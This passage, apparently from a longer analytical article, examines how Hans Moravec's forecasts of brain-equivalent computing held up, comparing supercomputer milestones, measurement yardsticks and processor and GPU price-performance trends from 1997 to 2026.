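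The choice of unit also affects the trend. In the roadmap's data, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. On LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Such differences widen over longer periods, and Nordhaus put the total improvement in computing since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used.

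### Peak and sustained speed

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it would do if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Its sustained speed is the rate a program actually reaches. LINPACK comes fairly close to the peak because it applies the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), TOP500's announcement of its June supercomputer ranking, gives the Chinese machine LineShine a peak of 2.74 exaflops and a sustained speed of 2.20 exaflops on LINPACK, or 80 percent of peak. Most programs reach a smaller share of the peak.

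MIPS ratings can have the same fault. According to Wikipedia's *Millions of instructions per second*, many published values are peak rates on artificial sequences with few branches. Moravec largely avoided this for 1990s machines by using benchmark scores, so comparing his later points with a GPU's peak speed means comparing a measured speed with a theoretical one.

### Precision

Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits. Scientific simulations often need 64, but neural networks work well with far fewer. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers is faster than on 32-bit ones, uses less chip area and halves the memory needed. Nvidia built 16-bit arithmetic into its GPUs in 2016, and its 2024 designs also handle 6-bit and 4-bit formats.

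Lower precision can raise a supercomputer's rating several times over. HPL-MxP, a variant of LINPACK, does most of the work in lower precision and then refines the answer. The American machine El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on it, 9.2 times its ordinary LINPACK result. LineShine's result was only 3.6 times its ordinary one. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the smaller gain largely to LineShine's design, which uses general-purpose processors without low-precision accelerators.

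The trend is also misleading if the precision changes from one generation of chips to the next. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that "Huang's law", which is often used to describe Nvidia's progress, moves from 16-bit arithmetic on older chips to 4-bit on newer ones, nearly doubling the apparent rate of improvement. With the precision held fixed, they found that the speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, every 1.67 years in 32-bit, and about every two to four years in 64-bit.

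Moravec didn't state a precision for his instructions, but his formula for early computers gives some idea of how he might have treated it. Under that formula, on a machine with about a billion units of memory, a 64-bit instruction carries 68 bits of information and a 16-bit one carries 44. A chip that did four times as many operations per second by dropping from 64 bits to 16 would therefore score about 2.6 times as high, rather than four times.

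### Uniform arithmetic and ordinary programs

GPUs run fastest when thousands of threads need the same operation at the same time and the data is already close to the arithmetic units. Part of the hardware waits when the program branches and threads need different operations, or when data has to come from memory outside the chip. The wait for memory has become a bigger problem. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues report, 32-bit arithmetic gets about 60 times faster in ten years, while off-chip memory bandwidth grows about eightfold. In the time it takes to fetch one number, a chip can therefore do about eight times as much arithmetic as it could ten years earlier.

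The HPCG benchmark tests for this. It solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so the machine does little arithmetic for each number it fetches. The June 2026 results, in petaflops, show how much one machine's ratings can differ.

| Machine | Low-precision LINPACK | Ordinary LINPACK (64-bit) | HPCG | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 7,920 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 360 |
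| El Capitan | 16,700 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 960 |
| Frontier | 11,400 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 810 |
| Aurora | 11,600 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 2,070 |

El Capitan's ratings differ by almost a factor of a thousand, enough to move a forecast by ten to twenty years. LineShine, which has no GPUs, reaches only 1 percent of its LINPACK speed on HPCG. General-purpose processors therefore also lose time waiting for memory, so leaving GPUs out of the comparison doesn't remove the problem.

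The same problem explains why Moravec got only about 40 MIPS from the Connection Machine, or about 10,000 useful instructions a second from each of its 4,096 processors. His program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids in new positions, which kept the processors waiting for data. Moravec thought the machine very good at problems that fit a single fixed grid, such as simulating the stresses in a solid object. But he found two ordinary workstations cheaper and more convenient, and he recalled that other laboratories with Connection Machines used theirs very little.

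### Three yardsticks

No single conversion from MIPS to FLOP/s is definitive, so three measures are useful for showing how much the dates depend on the choice. All three have the same target, 10^14 instructions or FLOP per second.

- **Strict:** the sustained speed of general-purpose processors. For a personal computer this is a benchmark result in MIPS, and for a supercomputer without accelerators it is a measured result such as LINPACK. It is the closest to what Moravec plotted.
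- **Middle:** peak 32-bit FLOP/s, including GPUs. It assumes that the program suits the hardware, but it gives no credit for cutting precision below 32 bits.
- **Loose:** peak 16-bit FLOP/s, including Tensor Cores. It is the closest to how neural networks use the hardware, and it produces the earliest dates.

The loose yardstick stops at 16-bit numbers, because including 8-bit or 4-bit ones would bring back the problem with Huang's law. It also leaves out the higher speeds Nvidia's chips reach when at least half the numbers in a matrix are zero, since most programs don't meet that condition.

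### Should GPUs count?

The best argument for counting GPUs comes from Moravec's own brain estimate, which is based on how the retina detects edges and motion. A program can detect an edge by multiplying neighbouring pixels by fixed weights and adding up the results, and GPUs are good at repeating these multiply-accumulates across a whole image. If 1,000 MIPS of this work matches a retina, there is little reason to require a general-purpose processor for it.

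Moravec also counted specialised hardware towards a machine's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at the speed a general-purpose computer would need to match its play. For a successful 1992 speech-recognition program, he counted both the 15-MIPS workstation it ran on and the workstation's 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the 1998 paper, asked why Moravec assumed that the cheap machine of the 2020s would be a general-purpose computer. He guessed that reprogrammable chips costing less than $6,000 could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue on other tasks as well as chess, and concluded that the hardware for human-level AI was already available. This was too optimistic even on Moravec's figures, in which Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS at chess was only a thirtieth of a brain's computing power.

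Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes paid off, as in graphics. But he thought that "the advantage may be fleeting", as it had been for modems, whose work ordinary processors were taking over. He had seen robotics groups take about five years to make special vision computers usable, by which time general-purpose machines offered the same power for less. Clemmensen replied that hardware designers then move on to harder tasks. He was closer to the truth about graphics chips, which became more flexible and took on scientific computing and then AI, rather than disappearing into the main processor. By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, 291 of the 500 machines in the TOP500 ranking used accelerators.

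One argument against using GPUs' peak speeds is that Moravec drew his curve from general-purpose machines. Adding GPUs at peak speed from some year onwards would create a jump partly by changing the measure, and readers could not tell how much of it came from cheaper computing. Moravec also judged the Connection Machine by the 40 MIPS he got from it, not by its processors' theoretical speed.

Moravec also wrote that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task. On this view, a GPU that did image work for a tenth of the cost would be a normal specialised machine, about three doublings ahead of the general trend. He added that when the task changes, as it usually does in research, the universal machine can be reprogrammed but the specialised one must be replaced. His brain figure assumes that 100,000 retina-sized pieces of tissue do many different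 jobs, and nobody knows how many of those jobs consist of uniform arithmetic.

This objection has weakened somewhat as AI has changed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the core of modern AI reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors, so a single GPU can run programs for vision, speech and text. The success of those programs doesn't prove that a brain's work would suit a GPU equally well, but it makes the middle yardstick reasonable for judging when fast enough hardware existed. The strict yardstick is better for judging whether Moravec's price curve held, because it measures later machines in much the same way as he measured the earlier ones.

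## When did supercomputers reach the forecast level?

In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 teraops before 2010, and in 1998 he expected the largest machines to pass 100 teraops by about 2008. Supercomputers passed both speeds early, in 2002 and 2005, but the first machine above 10 teraflops cost about 35 times the $10 million he had allowed.

### LINPACK and the TOP500 list

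The dates come from TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers that researchers in Germany and the United States have published twice a year since 1993. To enter, an operator runs the LINPACK benchmark and submits the result. The benchmark solves n linear equations, which takes about (2/3)n³ FLOP, and the score is that number divided by the running time. The operator chooses n, and a larger n usually gives a better score because the machine then spends more of its time on arithmetic and less on moving data between processors.

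The benchmark runs are long. In the November table from TOP500 (2003), the leading machine solved a system of 1,075,200 equations, which took about 8 × 10^17 FLOP and over six hours. A cheaper cluster in third place solved 520,000 equations, and it reached only half its best speed when solving 152,000.

The list depends on operators choosing to enter their machines, and its top ten doesn't include the largest AI clusters, such as Colossus 2. These gaps matter little here, since a faster unlisted machine could only make the true dates earlier than those based on the list.

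TOP500 ranks speed and not price, so the prices below come from laboratories and press reports.

| Machine | Year | LINPACK speed (teraflops) | Reported price | Teraflops per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White, United States | 2000 | 7.2 | $110 million | 0.65 |
| Earth Simulator, Japan (first above 10^13) | 2002 | 35.9 | $350 million | 1.0 |
| Virginia Tech cluster, United States | 2003 | 10.3 | $5.2 million | 20 |
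| BlueGene/L, United States (first above 10^14) | 2005 | 136.8 | – | – |
| Roadrunner, United States (first above 10^15) | 2008 | 1,026 | $120 million | 86 |
| Frontier, United States (first above 10^18) | 2022 | 1,102,000 | – | – |
| LineShine, China (leader in November 2026) | 2026 | 2,198,000 | – | – |

### Ten teraops for $10 million

The Earth Simulator, which NEC built in Yokohama for climate research, entered the TOP500 list in June 2002 at 35.86 teraflops. According to TOP500 (2002), this was almost five times the speed of ASCI White, the American weapons-laboratory machine it displaced from first place. Judged by speed alone, Moravec's 1988 forecast came true more than seven years before his deadline.

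The Earth Simulator was far from Moravec's forecast on price. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* puts the cost of the whole project at 60 billion yen. The Taipei Times (2002) gave about $350 million, and CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark* gave $350 million to $400 million over five years of development. At $350 million, each $10 million bought one teraflop, a tenth of what Moravec had forecast.

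In 2003 Virginia Tech met both the speed and the price in Moravec's 1988 forecast, about six years early, with a cluster of 1,100 Apple Power Mac G5 desktop computers. The cluster, with two processors in each computer, reached 10.28 teraflops and was the third machine ever to pass 10 teraflops. R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003) reports a cost of $5.2 million. Moravec cited the cluster in his own review of his forecasts, at about $6 million, though he dated it to 2004. Either price is well under the $10 million he forecast, which inflation would have raised to about $15 million by 2003.

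However, the cluster beat the speed target by only 3 percent. It reached 58 percent of its 17.6-teraflop peak, whereas the Earth Simulator reached 88 percent of its peak. A program that moved more data between processors than LINPACK does would have fallen further short of the peak, as Moravec's mapping program did on the Connection Machine.

The Virginia Tech cluster's price was also unusually low. In a joint announcement, the university and Mellanox, which supplied the cluster's network, described the cost as less than a tenth of the average for comparable systems. An ordinary 10-teraflop machine therefore cost more than $50 million in 2003. The price of a teraflop had to halve a little over twice to bring that down to $10 million, which would have happened in 2006 at one halving a year, or in 2008 at one every two years. The forecast still seems to hold, with a couple of years to spare,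 even if the Virginia Tech cluster is excluded as a bargain few buyers could have repeated.

Some later discussions of Moravec say his 10-teraops forecast came true in 2008. This is too late by any direct measure. The Earth Simulator reached that speed in 2002, and the Virginia Tech cluster met both the speed and the price in 2003. By 2008 the fastest machine, Roadrunner, was a hundred times faster than the forecast required, and at its price $10 million would have bought about 86 teraflops. The 2008 date fits only the slowest estimate of how quickly ordinary machines got cheaper, and Roadrunner's price suggests that they got cheaper faster than that.

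### A hundred teraops in the largest machines

Moravec was right that the fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his brain figure. Los Alamos National Laboratory installed ASCI Blue Mountain that year, which had a peak of 3.1 teraflops and reached 1.6 on the LINPACK benchmark. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, Moravec's figure was 33 times the machine's peak speed and 62 times its LINPACK speed.

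IBM's BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, closed the gap in seven years. Machine Design's *Fastest computer tops 100 teraflops* (2005) reported 135.3 teraflops in May, when the machine was half complete. It scored 136.8 on the June TOP500 list, with 65,536 processors. IBM then doubled its size again, and it reached 280.6. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), from November, described it as still the only machine ever to pass 100 teraflops. eWeek reported that BlueGene/L was nearly three times as fast as an average human brain. Dividing 280.6 teraflops by Moravec's figure, at one FLOP per instruction, gives the same ratio.

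BlueGene/L reached Moravec's forecast level about three years early. When his ten-year forecast period ended, TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) listed IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos at 1.026 petaflops, ten times his figure for the brain.

The result doesn't depend much on how MIPS are converted to FLOP/s. The line that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted converts the brain figure to 30 teraflops, which the Earth Simulator passed in 2002. The alternatives they considered, from 6 to 230 teraflops, give dates between the installation of ASCI White in 2000 and the enlarged BlueGene/L of late 2005, all before 2008. The result doesn't depend on accelerators either. Roadrunner relied on a version of the Cell chip from the PlayStation 3 game console, but BlueGene/L passed 100 teraflops without accelerators.

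Moravec was less exact about the cost of the largest machines, which he supposed would be tens of millions of dollars. Los Alamos National Laboratory put all phases of Roadrunner at about $120 million. *World's first petaflop-capable supercomputer is retired* (Physics Today, 2013) gives $121 million, and Time gives $133 million. But a tenth of Roadrunner would have been enough for his brain figure, and a tenth of the price is $12 million. A smaller machine would not cost exactly in proportion, since some of the expense is in design and installation, but it could cost well over $12 million and still be within his "tens of millions", so he was somewhat early on price too.

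Larger budgets don't explain the early dates. ASCI White and Roadrunner cost nearly the same, but Roadrunner, which came eight years later, was about 140 times faster. Speed at that price thus doubled about every 13 or 14 months, close to the yearly doubling that Moravec thought he saw in the late 1990s.

Since then, every machine on the list has come to far exceed the forecast level. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first listed machine to pass an exaflop. The November 2026 edition from TOP500 (2026) has LineShine in first place at 2.198 exaflops, about 22,000 times Moravec's brain figure. The slowest of the 500 machines runs at 2.857 petaflops, nearly 29 times the figure, according to Tom's Hardware.

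### What people used them for

Moravec expected that nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person, and he was almost entirely right about the machines that first passed his figures. Scientists used the Earth Simulator to model the atmosphere and oceans at resolutions as fine as 10 kilometres. Lawrence Livermore wanted BlueGene/L for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions, and early users ran simulations of metals on it, one with 2.1 billion atoms. Roadrunner simulated ageing weapons, viruses and distant parts of the universe until it shut down in March 2013. In his 2004 account, Moravec noted that several machines could by then do more than 10 trillion operations a second, "though not available for robotics work". The robotic vehicles he described ran on about a billion operations a second, which he equated to a guppy.

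Roadrunner was a small exception. Los Alamos staff ran PetaVision, a brain-inspired vision program, on it, and the laboratory's announcement, *Los Alamos Supercomputer Remains Fastest in World* (2008), described the result as opening the way to "human-like cognitive performance" in computers. This looks more like a demonstration on a new machine than a research programme. The laboratory had bought Roadrunner for weapons work and planned to run its first regular applications in January 2009.

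The prediction no longer holds in 2026. The US Department of Energy now buys supercomputers partly for AI. One example is Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge described in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Lux has over 4,000 GPUs and can do 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 20 exaflops in the 8-bit arithmetic used for training. Half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission, a government programme whose aims include training AI models on federal scientific data.

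Moravec's economic argument was sound for a machine that did one person's work, but it fails when the product of an expensive computation can be copied. Elsewhere in the 1998 paper, he imagined big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, which would process large training sets and distil the results into programs for huge numbers of robots. He didn't apply this idea to the question of who would pay for a supercomputer, and concluded that AI research had to wait for cheaper machines.

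### Simulating neurons one by one

A computer that passes 10^14 operations a second is still far too slow to simulate a brain cell by cell. Japan's K computer could do 10.5 petaflops on LINPACK, about a hundred times Moravec's figure. According to RIKEN, the research institute that ran it, Japanese and German researchers used all 82,944 of its processors in 2013 to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. By Moravec's totals, that is under 2 percent of the brain's neurons and about a tenth of its synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times longer than in real tissue. The researchers were testing the software and the machine, so they connected the neurons at random, and the network didn't do anything useful.

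At its LINPACK speed, K could have done 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in those 40 minutes, or about 15 billion FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions per neuron per second.

Part of this gap arises because Moravec's figure covers only the results that groups of neurons produce, while the K simulation had to track the state of every neuron and store the strength of every connection. The simulation used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire), whereas Moravec had allowed one byte for any synapse.

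Most of the gap, though, probably comes from the time processors spent fetching data from memory and waiting for one another, which LINPACK hardly tests. When a simulated neuron fires, the program has to pass the signal to about 6,000 synapses, whose data are spread over many processors. If each neuron fires five times a second, synapses receive about 5 × 10^13 signals in each simulated second. K had the capacity for almost half a million FLOP per signal, but updating a synapse takes only a few, so the processors must have spent nearly all their time fetching and waiting.

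The 2,400-fold slowdown is therefore a poor measure of how much computing a brain does, and it would be a mistake to scale up Moravec's number by it. The count of signals is more informative. If a tenth of the synapses carry 5 × 10^13 signals a second, all of them carry 5 × 10^14, which is five times Moravec's figure without counting the waiting or any arithmetic the program does on the signals.

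## How fast did computing get cheaper after 1997?

Moravec's list of machines stops in 1997, but he returned to the trend in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008). He wrote that personal computers of that year roughly matched the 0.1-gram brain of a guppy, and that a typical one would have to become at least 10,000 times more powerful to perform like a human brain. He put the guppy's brain at about 10,000 MIPS in the article but a tenth of that in 2004, and scaling by weight from the retina gives 5,000. The computer price he quoted is more useful than this uncertain comparison. An Apple MacBook cost $1,099 and did about 10,000 MIPS, which is about 9,100 MIPS per thousand dollars. If computing per dollar had doubled every year since the 1997 Gateway's 119 MIPS per thousand dollars, a thousand dollars would have bought 240,000 MIPS, or 27 times as much.

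Judging by the MacBook, computing per dollar has doubled every 21 months since 1997, or every 20 months after adjusting for inflation. That is much slower than the yearly doubling Moravec saw in the late 1990s, but almost exactly the pace needed to reach brain-equivalent computers by 2030. The true pace may have been a little faster, because a laptop gives less computing for the money than a desktop.

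Moravec now expected the gap to close in "20 or 30 years", between 2028 and 2038. A 10,000-fold increase takes 13.3 doublings, so his forecast implied a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Grace attributed the later date to his remark that "cost and size reductions have abated" since 1990. But he was describing the computers that control robots. Their price stopped falling around 1990 while their speed rose from about 1 MIPS to 10,000, so computing kept getting cheaper.

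In her own check in 2015, Grace found no slowdown. She estimated that hardware cost about $3 for each billion FLOP/s, compared with about $1 on Moravec's graph, and judged the two to be consistent. The gap is less than two doublings. But the point she read off the graph was 2.3 million MIPS per thousand dollars, which computing per dollar would reach by doubling only every 15 months from the Gateway. Doubling every year would have given 31 million MIPS per thousand dollars. By the same conversion to FLOP/s, her price was about 30 times too high for yearly doubling.

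### Why processors slowed

Until about 2005, ordinary processors improved faster than a 2030 date for brain-equivalent computers required. AI Impacts reviewed the long-run data and concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, or doubled every 14 months. One series it reviewed, from Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), extended data that came largely from Moravec's own list. That series rose from about 0.2 MIPS per dollar in 2000 to about 630 in 2014, which is the same rate, although growth seemed to fall off sharply in the last few years.

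Coyle and Hampton show where the slowdown came. They took scores from SPEC, the family of benchmarks Moravec had used for his 1990s machines, and matched them to the release prices of the processors in 2021 dollars. SPEC publishes two kinds of score. One measures how quickly a processor finishes a single task, and the other measures throughput, the number of tasks it finishes in a given time. For programs that work on whole numbers, throughput per dollar doubled about every 14 months from 2000 to 2005, every 33 months from 2005 to 2015, and every six years from 2015 to 2022. Single-task speed per dollar took 2.7 years to double even in the first period, and after 2015 its improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. (Coyle and Hampton print their rates as percentages a year, but they calculated them with base-10 logarithms. Their average of 19.5 for 2000 to 2005 means 0.195 orders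 of magnitude, or a doubling in about 18 months.)

The main cause was heat. Until about 2004, chip makers lowered the voltage each time they shrank transistors, so the power each transistor used fell in proportion to its area. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, let them add transistors and raise the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) without making a chip of a given size hotter. By the mid-2000s, lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. The voltage stopped falling, each new generation ran hotter, and clock speeds stalled because a cooler could not have removed the extra heat.

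Chip makers used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. More cores raise throughput, but a single task finishes no sooner unless a programmer can divide it among them. SPEC throughput scores therefore rose faster than single-task scores after 2005. Throughput growth also slowed from about 2015, as transistors shrank more slowly. Shortages during the pandemic raised prices, but the slowdown had started earlier.

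In his 1998 paper, Moravec included heat among the problems he expected the industry to overcome. The industry got around it by using many processors side by side, but the wave-based components he had hoped for did not replace ordinary transistors.

If processors were the only hardware available, Moravec's forecast would be wrong by decades. Suppose throughput per dollar doubled every 14 months from 1997 to 2000 and then followed Coyle and Hampton's rates. It would have doubled fewer than 12 times by 2022, out of the 19.7 doublings needed to get from the Gateway to 100 million MIPS. At one doubling every six years, the rest would take until about 2070. The estimate is rough because it uses the price of the chip instead of the whole computer and because SPEC scores come mostly from servers, but no reasonable correction would bring the date back to the 2020s.

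### GPU prices from 2006 to 2021

GPUs improved faster than this, though still more slowly than computers had in the 1990s. AI Impacts (2017) collected launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds, mostly for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. From about 2011 to 2017, the best performance per dollar available seemed to improve tenfold every 10 to 16 years, doubling every 3 to 4.8 years. As a check, AI Impacts used archived copies of a ranking of GPUs by performance per dollar from Passmark, a benchmarking company, and found a doubling every 3.7 years. This second series uses the prices Passmark listed at the time, so it includes older cards that shops had marked down.

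Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, treated this result as tentative. An error of half an order of magnitude hardly shows on a chart that covers 75 years, but it can hide all the progress made in five years. Some benchmarks gave the same machine a different score after an update. She also could not explain why hardware in many cases cost much less than the old trend would have predicted, even though progress looked slower than before.

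Sources may disagree partly because they count different things. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a blog post from soon after Moravec's article, put a system built around Nvidia's Tesla GPUs at about $2,500 per teraop. At that price, $1,000 bought 400 billion operations a second, about 44 times the MacBook's figure if one FLOP counts as one instruction. Grace's price for 2015, several years later, works out at only 333 billion for the same money. Comparing the two figures directly would suggest that computing had become more expensive, but every series that sticks to one measure shows it getting cheaper.

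In 2022, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted an exponential curve to their peak 32-bit speed per dollar. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval from 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs on the list that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. This difference could be due to chance, but Epoch AI suspected that it partly reflects laboratories spending more on better cards.

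Epoch AI also tracked the best-value GPU of each month, whose performance per dollar doubled only every 2.95 years. AI Impacts looked at the best-value cards too, so the two studies agree more closely than their main figures do. Epoch AI didn't state whether it adjusted prices for inflation, but adjusting them would shorten the doubling time by only about two months.

GPU speed per dollar grew more slowly after 2015, which a single rate for the whole period does not show. Coyle and Hampton reanalysed the same GPU data in 2021 dollars and allowed the rate to change in 2015. They found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years before then and every 3.7 years afterwards. They also tried to combine GPUs and processors into one index, but the result depends on how much of the world's computing each kind of chip does, which nobody knows. From 2015 to 2022 the combined index doubled every 3.6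 years if GPUs were doing half of the world's computing by 2022, and every 16 years if they were doing only a twentieth.

### Why GPUs recovered part of the pace

A GPU can run suitable programs faster without a faster clock by doing more work in each cycle. An ordinary processor uses much of its area for circuits that help one task finish quickly, such as those that predict which way a program will branch. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic.

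Nvidia then made further gains by specialising. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Tensor Cores began to handle 32-bit arithmetic in 2020. As single chips approached the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print, Nvidia began joining two into one GPU with its Blackwell generation in 2024.

Part of the gain in speed came with higher prices. The launch price of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled about every five years from 2007 to 2025, and that of each year's fastest model doubled every 3.4 years. Speed per dollar therefore grew more slowly than speed. It rose by 40.8 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 24 months, and by 31.3 percent a year in 32-bit, doubling every 31 months. These figures use prices not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the improvement slightly faster.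 Del Sozzo and colleagues left out about a third of the GPUs because they found no reliable price, and large customers negotiate their own terms. Even so, the 32-bit doubling time is close to the 2.46 years Epoch AI found using a much broader list of GPUs.

The 16-bit rate probably overstates the improvement buyers can expect. GPUs made before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those GPUs' 32-bit speed instead. The series therefore includes one large jump from the arrival of 16-bit hardware. The researchers doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because cutting precision and joining chips are short-term measures that may soon bring smaller gains.

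Some of the gain also came from Nvidia cutting back 64-bit arithmetic on many models to make room for lower precision. On the GPUs with few 64-bit units, 64-bit speed per dollar grew by only 4.9 percent a year, a doubling every 14 years. AI Impacts had already found in 2017 that 64-bit speed per dollar had not improved for five years. A climate modeller who needs 64-bit numbers has therefore benefited much less from the recovery than someone training a neural network.

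### The chips people bought after 2023

All these GPU studies give a chip that sold in the millions the same weight as one that hardly sold. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that weights each chip by the money spent on it. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it estimated how many units of 24 AI chips were sold, and calculated:

performance per dollar = sum of (rating × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

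The rating is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations by halving the bits gets the same rating, so the measure removes most of the distortion behind Huang's law. The prices are estimates, in 2025 dollars, of what buyers paid for the chip or module, excluding the server. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and for these Epoch AI used what the companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

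Inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, it grew by 45 percent a year. Growth was very uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024 it was only about 6 percent a year, because most spending went to Nvidia's H100, whose price hardly changed. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025, one Blackwell model, the GB300, accounted for more than half of all spending.

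The 49 percent figure depends heavily on where the series starts and stops, because its three years contain only one change of generation. The first and last quarters alone give a 2.5-fold gain, or a doubling every 2.1 years. But a longer comparison supports the 49 percent figure. Epoch AI reports that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but is about 200 times as fast. This gives it 37 times the performance per dollar, or a doubling every 21 months for nine years.

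The rating does not completely cancel out the effect of precision. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, most GPUs double their speed when the number of bits halves, but Nvidia's B300, from the same generation as the GB300, is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Its rating is therefore about one and a half times as high when based on 4-bit numbers. If Epoch AI rated the GB300 at 4 bits, some of the jump in 2025 benefits only programs that can use 4-bit numbers.

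### Does the long-run curve still bend upward?

Moravec's 1998 paper suggested that doubling times might keep shrinking. A 2023 forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, defends this view with newer hardware. It adds AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which cost $270 in 2023, to Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century and finds that the card lies on the curve. By the post's own fit, the doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years and still falling. If that trend continued, computing per dollar would improve about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with tenfold at a steady exponential rate.

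There is a reasonable argument for this position. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A study of GPUs alone measures one such S-shaped curve and misses the next technology, which may restore the earlier trend. According to the post, anyone who had extrapolated a steady exponential for a decade, at any point in the past century, would have guessed too low.

Nordhaus's decade-by-decade rates contradict this claim. Computing per dollar doubled every 18 months from 1945 to 1955 and then more slowly in each of the next three decades, so a forecast that extended the first decade's rate would have been too optimistic until the mid-1980s. A 1997 forecast that assumed yearly doubling was also too optimistic, by a factor of 27 for Moravec's MacBook.

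A commenter on the post, who described himself as an AI researcher and former chip designer, checked the curve against Wikipedia's list of the cheapest ways to buy computing. The first hundredfold improvement after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the third, ending with the RX 7600, took eleven. The doubling time grew from 11 months to 16 and then to 20, whereas it would have shrunk if the curve were bending upward.

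Wikipedia's list is weak evidence, though. AI Impacts examined an earlier version, in which progress from 1997 to 2015 was much faster, at tenfold every three years. It found that many entries lacked proper sources, and it could not confirm the 2015 price, which was more than ten times lower than any it had found. The RX 7600 is also a doubtful data point, because the post gives its speed as 32-bit in the text and as 8-bit in a table. That speed is also a GPU's peak, while the chart consisted largely of whole computers. Switching from processors to GPUs raises the curve once, but the curve would bend upward lastingly only if growth were faster after the switch.

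The years since 2023 are a cleaner test of the 0.93-year doubling time, which would have raised computing per dollar nearly eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold, and the top of its interval is only a fourfold rise. The best value in the series, Google's TPU v6e chip, offers about 2.5 times the average computing per dollar for the end of 2025, but only if priced at what Google pays to have it made.

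Other commenters objected that physics forbids such a curve. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Current chips are too far above this minimum for it to settle whether the curve can continue to 2030. The B300 does about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on 1,100 watts, or about 8 × 10^-14 joules per operation. That is tens of millions of times the minimum for erasing one bit, and still hundreds of thousands of times the minimum if each operation erases a hundred bits.

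The post's writer replied that the curve measures price as well as speed, and that prices could collapse as the industry grows. So far, Nvidia's launch prices have instead doubled every five years, though its large profit margins leave room for a fall. In the discussion, the same former chip designer cited accounts showing that Nvidia had $61 billion in revenue in the year to January 2024 and spent $17 billion on making and delivering its products. If it had charged only that cost, with nothing for profit or research, prices would have fallen 3.6-fold. That drop could happen only once and would give less than two doublings of computing per dollar.

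The evidence since 1997 fits a series of straight lines better than an upward curve. The change from processors to GPUs was the kind of shift the argument relies on, but GPUs never matched the rate of the 1990s over any long period. A new technology could still improve faster than GPUs have.

### The rates side by side

Moravec's date of 2030 requires computing per dollar to double every 20 months from 1997. The table compares this rate with the measured ones. Its last column gives the year in which computing per dollar would have reached his target if each rate had applied since 1997. These years are for comparing rates and are not forecasts. GPUs started with more computing per dollar than processors, so they reach the target sooner than the years in the GPU rows if counted at peak speed.

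| What was counted | Years | Prices | Doubling time (months) | Target year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace needed for 2030 | 1997–2030 | 1997 dollars | 20 | 2030 |
| MIPS of a whole computer, from the Gateway to the MacBook | 1997–2008 | Retail, 1997 dollars | 20 | 2030 |
| Processor throughput on whole-number programs | 2000–2005 | Chip release price, 2021 dollars | 14 | 2020 |
| Processor throughput on whole-number programs | 2005–2015 | Chip release price, 2021 dollars | 33 | 2051 |
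| Processor throughput on whole-number programs | 2015–2022 | Chip release price, 2021 dollars | 71 | 2113 |
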